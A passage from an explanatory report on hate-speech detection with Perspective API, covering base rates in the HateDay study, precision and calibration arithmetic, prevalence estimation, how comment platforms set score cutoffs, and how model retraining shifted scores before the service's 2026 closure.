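In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on tweets in which hate was as rare as it is on Twitter. They took all of the roughly 375 million tweets from a 24-hour period starting on 21 September 2022 and removed the retweets. They drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where Twitter users mostly write in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority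 label counted.

On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share was 0.4% in English, 0.2% in Kenya and 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets, which contain insults or swearing but no hate, were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones.

These shares depend heavily on the definition of hate, which here includes attacks on political groups, such as a tweet calling the German Greens vermin. Political attacks made up about 66% of the German hate, so leaving them out would cut the German share from 1.0% to about 0.3%. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used Twitter's own policy, which covered groups such as races and religions, to label a larger sample from the same day. It found that an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful across the eight languages.

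HateDay compares detectors by average precision, which doesn't require a cutoff. It is calculated by ranking the tweets from the highest score to the lowest, measuring the precision of the list down to each hateful tweet, and averaging the results. If the only three hateful tweets rank first, fourth and tenth, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average is 0.6. Random scores would give an average precision of roughly the base rate, so this measure, unlike the AUC, falls when hate becomes rarer.

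The table compares Perspective's identity-attack score with the research classifier that did best on HateDay in each language. Researchers had labelled the older datasets for earlier studies. All figures are average precision in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals for HateDay.

| Language | Perspective, older datasets | Research classifier, older datasets | Perspective, HateDay | Research classifier, HateDay |
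|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.9 | 38.2 | 10.1 ± 3.5 | 9.0 ± 3.9 |
| French | 40.1 | 35.7 | 37.7 ± 6.0 | 16.0 ± 4.2 |
| German | 53.6 | 64.3 | 18.8 ± 4.4 | 19.3 ± 5.0 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 54.9 | 34.1 ± 6.2 | 11.6 ± 3.3 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 18.7 | 14.5 ± 6.9 | 3.1 ± 1.7 |
| Arabic | 18.7 | 25.8 | 10.2 ± 5.6 | 5.8 ± 3.0 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | 90.2 | 11.1 ± 5.9 | 3.5 ± 2.3 |
| Turkish | 31.4 | 32.1 | 6.5 ± 3.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |

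(The paper also gives 58.9 for Perspective on the older English datasets. Perspective does not officially support Turkish.)

On the older datasets, the research classifier outperformed Perspective in five of the eight languages. On HateDay it did so only in German, by less than the margin of error. Perspective was clearly better in French and Spanish, but the English results are too close to show which is better. The research classifier may have done well on the older datasets partly because it was trained on some of them. Tonneau and colleagues add that Jigsaw built Perspective to work on unfamiliar text.

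Nigeria was an exception. A classifier trained on Nigerian tweets reached 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. That classifier had an advantage because some of the same researchers had built it, using a definition of hate that also shaped HateDay's labels.

Average precision depends on how common hate is in a sample, so Perspective's 95.1% on the English HateCheck and 10.1% on English tweets are not directly comparable. Random scores would get about 69% on HateCheck, where 69% of the sentences are hateful, and only 0.4% on the tweets. Perspective's average precision was about 25 times the base rate both on English tweets and on Indian tweets, where it reached 42.9%. The large gap between the two tweet samples may therefore mostly reflect how common hate was in each.

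### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 3%. Perspective had similar rates on Civil Comments in the audit of commercial services (79% and 3.3%). The table shows the detector's results on 10,000 comments at different base rates.

| Base rate | Hateful comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 of 5,000 | 150 of 5,000 | 96% |
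| 10% | 800 of 1,000 | 270 of 9,000 | 75% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 297 of 9,900 | 21% |
| 0.4% | 32 of 40 | 299 of 9,960 | 10% |

The detector has the same recall and false positive rate in every row. At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 harmless comments for every hateful one, so a 3% false positive rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

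*SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), which tests a commercial service that detects scams and bullying, is one of the few studies that report precision at realistic base rates. On a balanced set of English messages, the service's detector for social engineering (manipulating people into handing over money or access) had a precision of 95.7%. Its recall of 92.5% and false positive rate of 4.3% imply a precision of about 18% if one message in a hundred is harmful.

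Hate on Twitter is hard to detect both because it is rare and because the non-hateful tweets that score highest look a lot like it. On average, 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each HateDay sample were offensive but not hateful. Others mentioned hate without endorsing it, such as one in which a user asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". The best detectors also missed a disproportionate share of political hate in 10 of the 12 samples. No cutoff gave both precision and recall above 50% in any sample.

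In the 2026 follow-up, Tonneau and colleagues also tested a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and found that it caught much of the hate, but with very low precision.

The ranking is still useful if people check the results. In the follow-up, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. At a base rate of 0.29%, 100,000 tweets contain 290 hateful ones. Moderators who read the top 3,200 would find about 145 of them. They would read about 22 tweets for each hateful one they found, compared with about 345 if they picked tweets at random.

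On HateDay, reviewing the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. Catching 70% to 90% would require reviewing the top 10%, which for English meant 5.1 million tweets a day.

### Converting a score to another base rate

The same arithmetic applies to a single score. Suppose a score *s* is calibrated on material that is half hateful, which is one of the two readings of Perspective's scores in section 1. If the base rate is really *p*, the odds that a comment with that score is hateful are

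odds = *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a comment with a given score is hateful are the odds before we knew the score multiplied by a ratio. That ratio is how common the score is among hateful comments divided by how common it is among harmless ones. In half-hateful material the prior odds are 1, so *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) must equal the ratio. In other material, we multiply the ratio by the prior odds there, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

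At a base rate of 1%, the odds that a comment scoring 0.9 is hateful are 9 × 1/99 = 1/11. Comments with that score include one hateful comment for every eleven harmless ones, so the probability is 1/12, or about 8%.

| Score on an even split | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 31% | 4% | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8% | 3.5% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 28% |

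At a base rate of *p*, a comment with a score of 1 − *p* has an even chance of being hateful. If the base rate is 1%, a client who considered a missed attack and a wrongful flag equally bad would therefore need a cutoff of 0.99. If the client considered a missed attack four times as bad, the cutoff would be about 0.96. The table applies to comments with exactly the score shown. Precision above a cutoff is higher, because some flagged comments score well above it.

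The conversion assumes that only the proportion of hateful comments changes. The scores of hateful comments, and those of harmless ones, must each be distributed the same way in the new material as in the even split. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, contrast this with the assumption that a comment with a given score is equally likely to be toxic wherever it appears. If that were true, a score that meant a 90% chance of toxicity in one collection would mean the same in another, and converting it would be a mistake.

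Neither assumption is safe for hate speech. A football forum and an immigration forum probably differ in their harmless comments as well as in how much hate they contain. If harmless comments score higher on the immigration forum, a score of 0.9 is weaker evidence of hate there, and the first assumption fails. The second assumption also fails if comments with the same score differ in kind between the two forums.

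The election tweets from section 1 allow a rough check of the formula. A toxicity score of 0.7 meant a probability of about 0.2 for those tweets, which is what the formula gives if about 10% of tweets to candidates were toxic. That share is plausible, but Vidgen and colleagues don't report it. Nobody outside Jigsaw knows whether identity attack was calibrated on an even split, so a client should use the formula as a warning about high scores and label some of its own comments to find the real probabilities.

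### Estimating how much hate there is

Researchers often count the texts above a cutoff and report the result as the amount of hate. With the detector from the example and a base rate of 1%, they would count 3.77% of comments as hate, nearly four times the true share. The problem also affects comparisons between periods. If the true share doubled to 2%, the counted share would rise only to 4.54%, an increase of about a fifth.

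A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the count:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate).

In the example, this gives (3.77 − 3) ÷ (80 − 3) = 1%. But when hate is rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change the estimate a lot. A researcher who assumed a rate of 2.5% instead of 3% would get 1.6%, and one who assumed 3.5% would get 0.35%. Error rates from another dataset are rarely accurate to within half a percentage point.

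Vidgen and colleagues avoided a cutoff by recalibrating Perspective's toxicity score. They used their 1,000 labelled election tweets to fit a curve that converts each score into the probability that a majority of their annotators would call the tweet toxic. They fitted it with two methods, which gave similar results. Isotonic regression produces a step function that never decreases as the score rises, while a Bayesian method produces a smooth curve and estimates its uncertainty.

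Adding up the probabilities then gives an estimate of the number of toxic tweets. If 50 tweets each have a raw score of 0.7 and a recalibrated probability of 0.2, about 10 of them are probably toxic. A cutoff of 0.7 would count all 50, and a cutoff of 0.8 would count none.

They fitted the curve to 80% of the tweets and tested it on the rest. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for not toxic), fell from 0.25 to 0.06, where lower is better. The drop is good evidence that the raw scores were much too high, but weaker evidence that the new probabilities were accurate for individual tweets. If 6% of the tweets were toxic, giving every tweet a probability of 0.06 would also produce a Brier score of about 0.06.

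The change mattered most for candidates who received few tweets, such as Ivan Lewis, with 3,700. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000, the recalibrated timeline of abuse resembled the one from a cutoff of 0.8.

Recalibration is least reliable among low scores, where it has to be most precise. If none of 50 labelled tweets in a low band is toxic, the true rate could still be several per cent. In a band of a million tweets, even a rate of 1% adds 10,000 toxic tweets to the total. The fitted curve reduces this uncertainty by using the neighbouring bands, but rare hate that a model scores low is still easy to undercount.

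A curve fitted to one collection may also be wrong for the next. Wu and Resnick calibrated on a collection in which 20% of cases were positive, then simulated one in which 60% were. Only that share had changed, so the first assumption was correct. Using the rival assumption would have produced an estimate of 24% with a weak classifier and 53% with a strong one. In another simulation, the rival assumption was correct and the true share was 33%, but using the first assumption with a weak classifier produced an estimate of 98%.

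Wu and Resnick found a smaller version of the same problem when they used Perspective's toxicity score to track comments on news stories in 2022. They had about 1,150 hand-labelled comments from each of Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Towards the end of the year, Twitter's estimated toxicity was higher than Reddit's under one assumption and lower under the other. They lean towards the rival assumption for toxicity, because a comment's wording is what makes readers see it as toxic.

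Wu and Resnick say that a classifier adds little to a single estimate from a single collection, since people can label a random sample and count the hateful comments. But when hate is rare, a random sample contains very little of it. At a base rate of 1%, 1,000 labelled comments would include about 10 hateful ones, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. Wu and Resnick therefore suggest using the scores to sample high-scoring comments more heavily for labelling, then adjusting the estimate to correct for this.

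### When the errors depend on what is being studied

Researchers often count hateful comments to answer a further question, such as whether comments that mention race attract more hate or whether hateful comments get more likes. Suppose a site has 10,000 comments that mention race and 10,000 that don't, and 1% of each group is hateful. The detector's recall is 80% for both groups, but its false positive rate is 6% for comments that mention race and 2% for the others.

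| | Hateful comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions race | 80 of 100 | 594 of 9,900 | 6.7% |
| Doesn't mention race | 80 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 2.8% |

The researcher would report that hate is 2.4 times as common in comments that mention race as in comments that don't, although the true rates are equal. Collecting more comments would not correct this error and would make the false result look more certain.

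TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, demonstrated this with Perspective's toxicity score, not identity attack. They compared its yes-or-no decisions with the human labels for 448,000 comments from Civil Comments. Perspective was 92% accurate, with an F1 score of 0.79, but it was more likely to wrongly call a comment toxic if the comment involved a racial or ethnic identity. The correlation was only 0.12. (They describe such comments as disclosing the writer's identity, but the labels record which groups a comment mentions.)

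Even so, the errors changed the results of two regressions, which estimate how one variable relates to several others. When the researchers predicted toxicity from likes and identity, Perspective's decisions produced a small negative effect of likes that was absent when they used the human labels. When they predicted identity from likes and toxicity, Perspective's decisions hid a direct relationship between likes and identity.

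Classification errors can do more than weaken a real effect, though many researchers assume otherwise. TeBlunthuis and colleagues explain that the assumption holds for a simple regression with one explanatory variable and errors unrelated to it, but not in general. In one of their simulations, related errors reversed the sign of the estimated effect. Reporting accuracy or F1 doesn't help, because neither shows whether the errors are related to what is being studied. Of the 48 studies they reviewed, 85% reported their classifier's performance, but only one corrected its results for errors.

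Their remedy is to have people label a random subsample and use it to learn how the errors behave. If the classifier measures the outcome, the correction starts from this equation:

*P*(flagged | *z*) = *P*(hateful | *z*) × *P*(flagged | hateful, *z*) + *P*(harmless | *z*) × *P*(flagged | harmless, *z*).

Here *z* stands for the other variables, such as whether a comment mentions race. For comments that mention race in the example, the equation gives the share flagged as 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.06 = 0.067. The labelled comments show how recall and the false positive rate vary with *z*. For each unlabelled comment, the method includes both possibilities, hateful and harmless, weighted by their probability. It then uses maximum likelihood to find the values that best explain all the data together.

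If the classifier measures an explanatory variable instead, the method also needs a model of how common that variable is, and it must allow the classifier's errors to depend on the outcome. In four main simulations, with classifiers that were 72% to 74% accurate, the method was the only correction tested that gave consistent estimates every time. Using the hand labels alone also gave consistent estimates, but less precise ones. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore advise researchers to start with hand labels and add a classifier only if the labels aren't enough to answer the question.

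The correction assumes that the human labels are true and that the errors are modeled correctly. Both assumptions are uncertain for hate speech, because annotators often disagree and a detector's errors may depend jointly on dialect, language and the group named.

When hate is rare, researchers also have to label many more posts to find enough examples. TeBlunthuis and colleagues corrected their Civil Comments results with 10,000 random labels, but toxic comments are far more common there than hateful tweets are on Twitter. At the 0.4% base rate of English tweets in HateDay, 10,000 labels would include about 40 hateful tweets. If half of them mentioned race, recall would be estimated from only 20 tweets that mention race and 20 that don't, and an estimate of 80% could easily be off by 15 percentage points or more.

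## How comment systems set their cutoffs

A comment section has to publish, hold or remove each comment as it arrives, whereas a researcher counting hateful comments can label a sample and correct the total. Many sites relied on ready-made software whose developers had already chosen which Perspective score to use, a default cutoff and an action for comments above it. The score was usually toxicity, so a site could use Perspective for years without using the identity-attack score.

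### Warnings and flags

Coral Talk, an open-source commenting system, served nearly 50 publishers in 12 countries, including The Wall Street Journal, according to company figures that Rieder and Skop cite. Its Perspective plugin applied a default cutoff of 0.8 to the toxicity score. According to Coral's *Toxic Comments*, the writer of a comment that scored above the cutoff saw a warning and could edit the comment. If the new version scored below 0.8, the software published it. Otherwise the comment stayed hidden until a moderator accepted or rejected it.

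In its technical reference, Coral writes instead that the plugin will "reject" comments above the cutoff. The launch announcement, Coral's *Toxic Avenging*, supports the first account, since it says a moderator makes the final decision. According to the reference, the plugin also skipped the check if Perspective took more than 300 milliseconds to answer, in which case no cutoff could catch an attack.

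AI Business' *Jigsaw says its AI-based comment moderation service now processes 500m requests* reports a study with OpenWeb, an audience-engagement company, in which 34% of warned users edited their comments and 54% of the edited texts met the site's standards. About 18% of warnings (0.34 × 0.54) therefore led to an edited comment that met the standards. Some users reworded the same remark so that the model would miss it, and under Coral's rules such a comment would have been published immediately. Coral allowed only one edit per comment to make this harder.

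The Perspective plugin for the forum software Discourse had separate cutoffs, with suggested values of about 0.85 for warning a writer and 0.9 for flagging a submitted post to moderators. A forum's owner could apply them to toxicity or severe toxicity, an attribute for "very toxic" comments, but not to identity attack. With the default cutoffs, the plugin flagged "I f*****g love you man" for toxicity but not for severe toxicity. The comment probably wouldn't have been flagged for identity attack either, since that attribute rarely flagged harmless profanity in HateCheck.

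A mistaken flag in Coral delayed a harmless comment. In Discourse, it mainly took up moderators' time, but a real attack could stay visible until a moderator reviewed it. Discourse's instructions describe a score of 1 as "extremely toxic", although the score doesn't measure severity, so an owner who raised the cutoff to catch only the most severe posts would instead have caught the posts the model rated most likely to be toxic.

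Discourse later offered a tool with a separate cutoff for each of seven categories, including identity attack. Its scores came from Detoxify, the open model that Chance and colleagues used to select their texts, so a cutoff tested on Perspective would have had to be retested on Detoxify. Discourse's staff found that the tool suited forums that tolerated no abuse but flagged too much on more lenient ones, and they planned to replace it with a language model that follows each forum's instructions.

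ThemeHouse's *Google Perspective Integration Options* lists seven attributes, none of which is identity attack, and a single cutoff for all of them. According to Coral's *PerspectiveExternalIntegration*, later versions of Coral let sites choose the Perspective model as well as the cutoff, so a site could presumably have switched to identity attack.

### Bulk approval at The New York Times

In 2017, The New York Times had 14 moderators reading about 12,000 comments a day (CNN, 2017) and opened only 10% of its articles to comments. That June it introduced Moderator, a tool it had built with Jigsaw and a design partner. Etim (2017), in *The Times Sharply Increases Articles Open for Comments, Using Google’s Technology*, explains that the tool ranked most comments by a "summary score" based on their potential for obscenity, their toxicity and the likelihood that a Times moderator would reject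 them. The tool's data included more than 16 million comments the paper had already moderated. Identity attack was not one of the three factors, although a model trained on past rejections may have learned to recognise some identity attacks.

The BBC's *Google AI polices newspaper comments* describes how moderators could read low-scoring comments first, which put acceptable comments online sooner. Even without a cutoff, a harmless comment that scored too high because it mentioned gay people would then have waited longer. The Times knew of this kind of bias. According to AlgorithmWatch, it tested for itself how Perspective scored different identities and told its moderators the results.

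The tool also let moderators approve comments in bulk. A moderator might read the comments with a 15% to 20% chance of rejection and, if they were acceptable, approve everything from 0% to 20%. Etim told Nieman Lab (*The New York Times, with a little help from automation*, 2017) that the newspaper could choose different rules for each section and keep some sections moderated entirely by people.

Such a check is more reliable when the moderator reads more comments. If 30 comments from the band are all acceptable, the true share of unacceptable ones there could still be almost 10%. The moderator also has to assume that comments scoring below 15% are safer than those just above, which may be false for politely worded hate. Reading a few of the lowest-scoring comments too would test that assumption.

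The New York Times's Moderator tool was approving about 20% of comments automatically in 2017, according to Digital Trends. *New York Times*, a post on Google's blog (Adams, 2018), reports that the newspaper had tripled the number of articles open to comments. The Times automated approval, so the tool's mistakes could let an attack through but could not delete a comment.

### Queues, two cutoffs and automatic removal

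Rieder and Skop use the word "orchestration" for a client's decisions about how to use a score. At one extreme, the score is a label on a moderator's screen or a way to order the queue, and a person still decides about each comment. Moderator's sliders gave the software a larger role by letting staff act on groups of comments. One interviewee said that this "really lightens up the mental load" of expecting something awful at any moment. At the other extreme, the software hides comments above a cutoff without human review.

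Between these extremes, a site can use two cutoffs. The software publishes comments that score below the lower cutoff, removes those that score above the upper one, and leaves the rest for moderators to read. Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (2017), in *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation*, tested this arrangement on 1.6 million comments from Gazzetta, a Greek sports site with two full-time moderators. In their experience, moderators were "baffled" when asked to set the two cutoffs, but could easily say what share of comments they had time to read.

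So they started from that share. If moderators can read 20% of comments, the program tries every possible lower cutoff and pairs it with the upper cutoff that leaves 20% in between. It then picks the pair with the highest value of

5 × *R* × *A* ÷ (4 × *R* + *A*),

where *R* is the share of automatic removals that are correct and *A* is the share of automatic approvals that are correct. The formula gives *A* more weight because moderators worried more about publishing abuse than about removing harmless comments.

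Jigsaw advised against leaving removal to the software. Its documentation, which ModsysML's *Google* reproduces, says that models "will always make some mistakes" and that people must be able to catch and correct them. According to Jigsaw's Conversation AI page, the models miss kinds of abuse they have not seen before and flag harmless comments that resemble past abuse. Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs are examples of such harmless comments. Yet Hao reported in 2021 that Jigsaw was working on automatic removal for content the model classified with high confidence, so the company's position was less firm than its documentation suggests.

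### What moving the lower cutoff does

Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments, of which 200 are attacks, with scores spread as follows.

| Score | Attacks | Harmless comments | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or above | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 0.7 to below 0.9 | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 0.5 to below 0.7 | 40 | 250 | 14% |
| 0.3 to below 0.5 | 30 | 640 | 4.5% |
| 0.1 to below 0.3 | 25 | 1,800 | 1.4% |
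| Below 0.1 | 15 | 7,000 | 0.2% |

The site removes everything scoring 0.9 or above, which deletes 40 attacks and 10 harmless comments. The next table shows what happens as it lowers the other cutoff, assuming moderators make no mistakes. The third column uses a pace of about 860 comments per moderator per day, calculated from the Times's figures.

| Lower cutoff | Comments to read | Moderator days | Attacks published | Extra comments read per extra attack caught |
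|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 150 | 0.2 | 110 | – |
| 0.5 | 440 | 0.5 | 70 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 1,110 | 1.3 | 40 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 2,935 | 3.4 | 15 | 73 |

Each reduction in the cutoff catches fewer additional attacks and requires more reading. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) found similar diminishing returns in simulations of two-cutoff systems. Returns can diminish faster in real data. In *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, reviewing the 1% of tweets with the highest scores meant reading 9,200 a day. This was one-sixtieth of the reading a random search would need to find the same amount of hate, which implies that the review caught about 60% of it. Catching 76% meant reading 10% of tweets, or about 92,000 a day.

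The upper cutoff affects the workload much less. If the invented site stopped removing comments automatically, its moderators would have only 50 more to read, and they would keep 10 harmless ones that the system would have removed. When attacks are rare, nearly all the reduction in work comes from publishing low-scoring comments unread, so following Jigsaw's advice adds little work.

If moderators can't read every comment above the lower cutoff, the site must also choose which ones they see. In its documentation, Jigsaw suggests that a platform with few moderators hold only comments scoring 0.9 or above. It suggests that a publisher with a large team might read everything but spend more time on comments scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model's predictions are uncertain.

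Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared these priorities in a simulation. They trained BERT models on Wikipedia comments, sent between 0.1% and 20% of test comments to an imaginary moderator who was always right, and let the model decide the rest. The accuracy of the whole system is then

model's accuracy + share reviewed × share of reviewed comments that the model had wrong.

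Suppose a model classifies 96% of comments correctly and moderators read 10% of all comments. If the model was wrong about a fifth of the comments they read, and they correct those errors, the system as a whole is 98% accurate. Sending moderators the comments with scores closest to 0.5 raised the system's AUC by about 0.01 more than sending them the highest-scoring comments. But as moderators read more, sending the highest-scoring comments eventually uncovered more of the model's errors. This happened sooner on Civil Comments, where toxic comments were rarer.

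The result supports having moderators read the uncertain comments only if the software can act on the rest without a human. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that models can give confident but wrong scores to reclaimed words and counter-speech. A moderator who reads only comments with middling scores would never see those errors. For sites where only a moderator can remove a comment, they suggest sending moderators a mixture of high-scoring and uncertain comments.

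### From costs to a cutoff

By the rule from section 1, if a score is a real probability, the best cutoff is *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a wrongful flag and *M* is the harm from a missed attack.

*F*, the harm done by a wrongful flag, depends on what happens to a flagged comment. Suppose a missed attack does 20 units of harm. On a site that holds comments for review, a wrongful flag does 1 unit of harm by taking up the moderator's time and making the writer wait, so the cutoff should be 1 ÷ (1 + 20), or about 0.05. On a site that deletes flagged comments, a wrongful flag does 30 units of harm, so the cutoff should be 30 ÷ (30 + 20) = 0.6.

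These cutoffs are probabilities, but the scores in the example are not calibrated, so a site must use the last column of the first table. The holding site should review comments scoring 0.5 or above, because 14% of those between 0.5 and 0.7 are attacks, compared with only 4.5% in the next band down. Its moderators read 490 comments, of which 360 are harmless, and miss 70 attacks, for a total cost of 360 × 1 + 70 × 20 = 1,760 units. The deleting site should remove only comments scoring 0.9 or above. It deletes 10 harmless comments and misses 160 attacks, for a total cost of 10 × 30 + 160 × 20 = 3,500 units. If the holding site mistook the raw scores for probabilities and used a cutoff of 0.05, its moderators would have to read at least 2,985 comments.

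A site that can publish, review or delete needs two cutoffs. Let *R* be the cost of a review. Publishing is cheaper than reviewing when *p* × *M* < *R*, where *p* is the probability of an attack, and deleting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *F* < *R*. The cutoffs are therefore

lower = *R* ÷ *M* and upper = 1 − *R* ÷ *F*.

With the same costs, the cutoff is 5% for review and 97% for automatic deletion. No band in the example reaches 97%, so the site should delete nothing automatically. Review stops being worthwhile when the two cutoffs meet, which here would happen if a review cost 12 units.

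Vuukle's *Auto moderation* describes a comment widget that, by default, holds comments above a toxicity limit for a moderator. The site owner can change one setting to reject them automatically instead. The limit is a separate setting, so an owner who chose it for review may forget to raise it when switching to automatic rejection.

### Who should choose

Jigsaw knew its scores best, and only Jigsaw could make sure that a score of 0.8 meant roughly the same thing from one model to the next. But it didn't know how many moderators a client had or what the client did with flagged comments. Rieder and Skop also worry about many sites adopting one standard of acceptable speech. Other news outlets already used the model trained on the Times's rejections, and so applied the Times's idea of a good comment to their own comment sections.

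A software default helps a small site that has neither labelled comments nor time to test. The confusion among moderators that Pavlopoulos and colleagues describe is a good reason to offer one. But site owners may keep the default where it doesn't fit. For example, Coral introduced its default of 0.8 when the plugin supported only English, and German comments need a different cutoff.

The site's owner knows the consequences of mistakes and so has the best claim to choose the cutoff, but also needs evidence. *How to select thresholds*, a guide from Unitary, the company behind Detoxify, recommends using labelled data for the best results and judging the cutoff by eye only when a site has no labels or technical staff. Coral showed moderators each comment's score to help them judge by eye. A better default might be to ask the owner how many comments the staff can read and what happens to the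 others, then work out the cutoffs from a labelled sample.

Readers can also set their own cutoffs. Jigsaw's browser plug-in Tune let them adjust how much toxicity they saw on sites such as YouTube and Reddit. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that tuning models such as Perspective to individual people improved accuracy by 86% on average, which is strong evidence that one setting suits few readers. But Rieder and Skop point out that a filter on one reader's screen leaves the attack in place for everyone who wants to see it. Even if the person a comment targets hides it from herself, her neighbours and employer can still see it.

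## What happens to a cutoff when the model is retrained or replaced

A cutoff stays in a site's settings until someone changes it, but Jigsaw could change the model behind the score at any time. Clients could not keep using an older version, and Jigsaw did not announce every update. A forum owner who chose a cutoff of 0.9 in 2019 could have been applying a different rule by 2023 without changing the cutoff. The problem will be larger from January 2027, because every client will need a different detector.

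### A model that reads characters

The multilingual model that Lees and colleagues describe reads the bytes that encode each character. Many other language models split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so a misspelling such as "id1ot" can break a familiar word into fragments that the model rarely saw in training. At each position, the multilingual model considers blocks of one to four bytes, and it learns during training how much weight to give each block. This single model handles many languages, whereas Jigsaw had previously trained a separate model for each.

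To test the new model on disguised text, Lees and colleagues replaced up to half of the letters in English comments with lookalikes, such as "4" for "a". All the models got worse, but the new one beat the old Perspective model at every level of disguise. Two thirds of the hateful sentences that Perspective missed in HateCheck had altered spellings, so the HateCheck result may have changed most if Jigsaw later moved English to the new model, as it planned.

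On ordinary English comments, the new model's AUC for toxicity was 0.977, compared with 0.974 for the old one. A client that kept its cutoff could still miss more attacks, because a new model could give every comment a lower score and keep the same AUC.

### The same texts in 2020 and 2023

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. Its creators scored sentences with Perspective before September 2020 and chose 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. Researchers give a language model the first part of each sentence, the prompt, and check whether its continuation is abusive. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the sentences in February 2023.

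| Toxicity score of the full sentence | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or above | 25,000 | 5,228 |
| 0.5 to below 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.25 to below 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| Below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |

The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues call this a 49% reduction, although their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way.

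The way the sentences were sampled exaggerates the fall. Most web text scores low, so a sample with equal numbers from each quarter of the scale contains unusually many sentences that the old model overrated. Almost any other model would give those sentences lower scores. But scores also fell for text that nobody had selected by score. UDDIA, a method for making language models less abusive, had a published average worst-case toxicity of 33.2%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs a few months later, the figure was 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the change.

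Many of the lower scores corrected obvious mistakes. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Are you developing an IoT product" dropped from 0.78 to 0.02. But a remark about "assloads of animated shorts" rose from 0.14 to 0.60. Because some scores rose while others fell, the texts ranked in a different order, and no new cutoff could exactly reproduce the old decisions.

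The change also reordered a public ranking. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford, compared 37 language models partly by how often their outputs counted as toxic. It scored each model's outputs when the model was added and kept those scores, so models added earlier had scores from an older version of Perspective, which tended to give higher scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023, less than six months after HELM's release, 13 models' results changed and 24 models changed places. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th to 23rd, although its outputs were the same.

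To prevent this, they recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A newspaper could likewise rescore the same few hundred old comments every month. If the scores change, the model has changed and the newspaper needs to check its cutoff.

### Identity-attack results from 2020 and 2024

The prompt counts and the ranking concern toxicity, but Pozzobon and colleagues also compared the 2020 and 2023 scores for the other attributes, including identity attack. They used the Wasserstein distance, which for two sets of scores of equal size means sorting both sets from lowest to highest, pairing the scores in order, and averaging the gaps between pairs. Threat (0.189) and severe toxicity (0.153) changed most. Flirtation (0.046), profanity (0.093) and toxicity (0.097) changed least.

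The paper gives no figure for identity attack, but by that order it must lie between 0.097 and 0.153. Identity-attack scores therefore changed by at least about 0.1 on average. That is enough to matter for a cutoff, though the figure comes from web sentences chosen for their toxicity scores and does not show whether scores rose or fell.

HateCheck tested Perspective in December 2020, near the start of this period. The audit of five commercial services and the German newspaper study used it in 2024, after the period ended. All three used a cutoff of 0.5 for at least some results, but that cutoff may have been stricter in one year than in another. HateCheck found that Perspective flagged too many harmless sentences, while the audit found that it missed three quarters of the hate in ToxiGen. The two studies tested different texts, which probably explains most of the contrast, but retraining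 may explain some of it. A client in 2026 can't assume that either study's error rate applies to its own use of Perspective.

### The closure and what remains

Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access and larger quotas in February 2026, and Perspective API will run until 31 December. Jigsaw's notice says that AI has advanced so that "there is now less demand for a standalone tool", but includes no usage figures. It also says that Jigsaw's mission has moved on to other problems. Jigsaw offers clients no direct help with migration and says only that "various tools" inspired by Perspective are available. Discourse staff recommended that forums using the Perspective plugin migrate to a different tool.

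Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should not have depended on a service they did not control. In the 241 papers they surveyed, researchers often picked a cutoff study by study and did not report it. Jigsaw's guidance on cutoffs did not solve this, because it had been tested only on particular collections and tasks. If a paper gives neither the cutoff nor the date of scoring, readers can't tell whether its results differ from another paper's because of the texts, the cutoff or the model.

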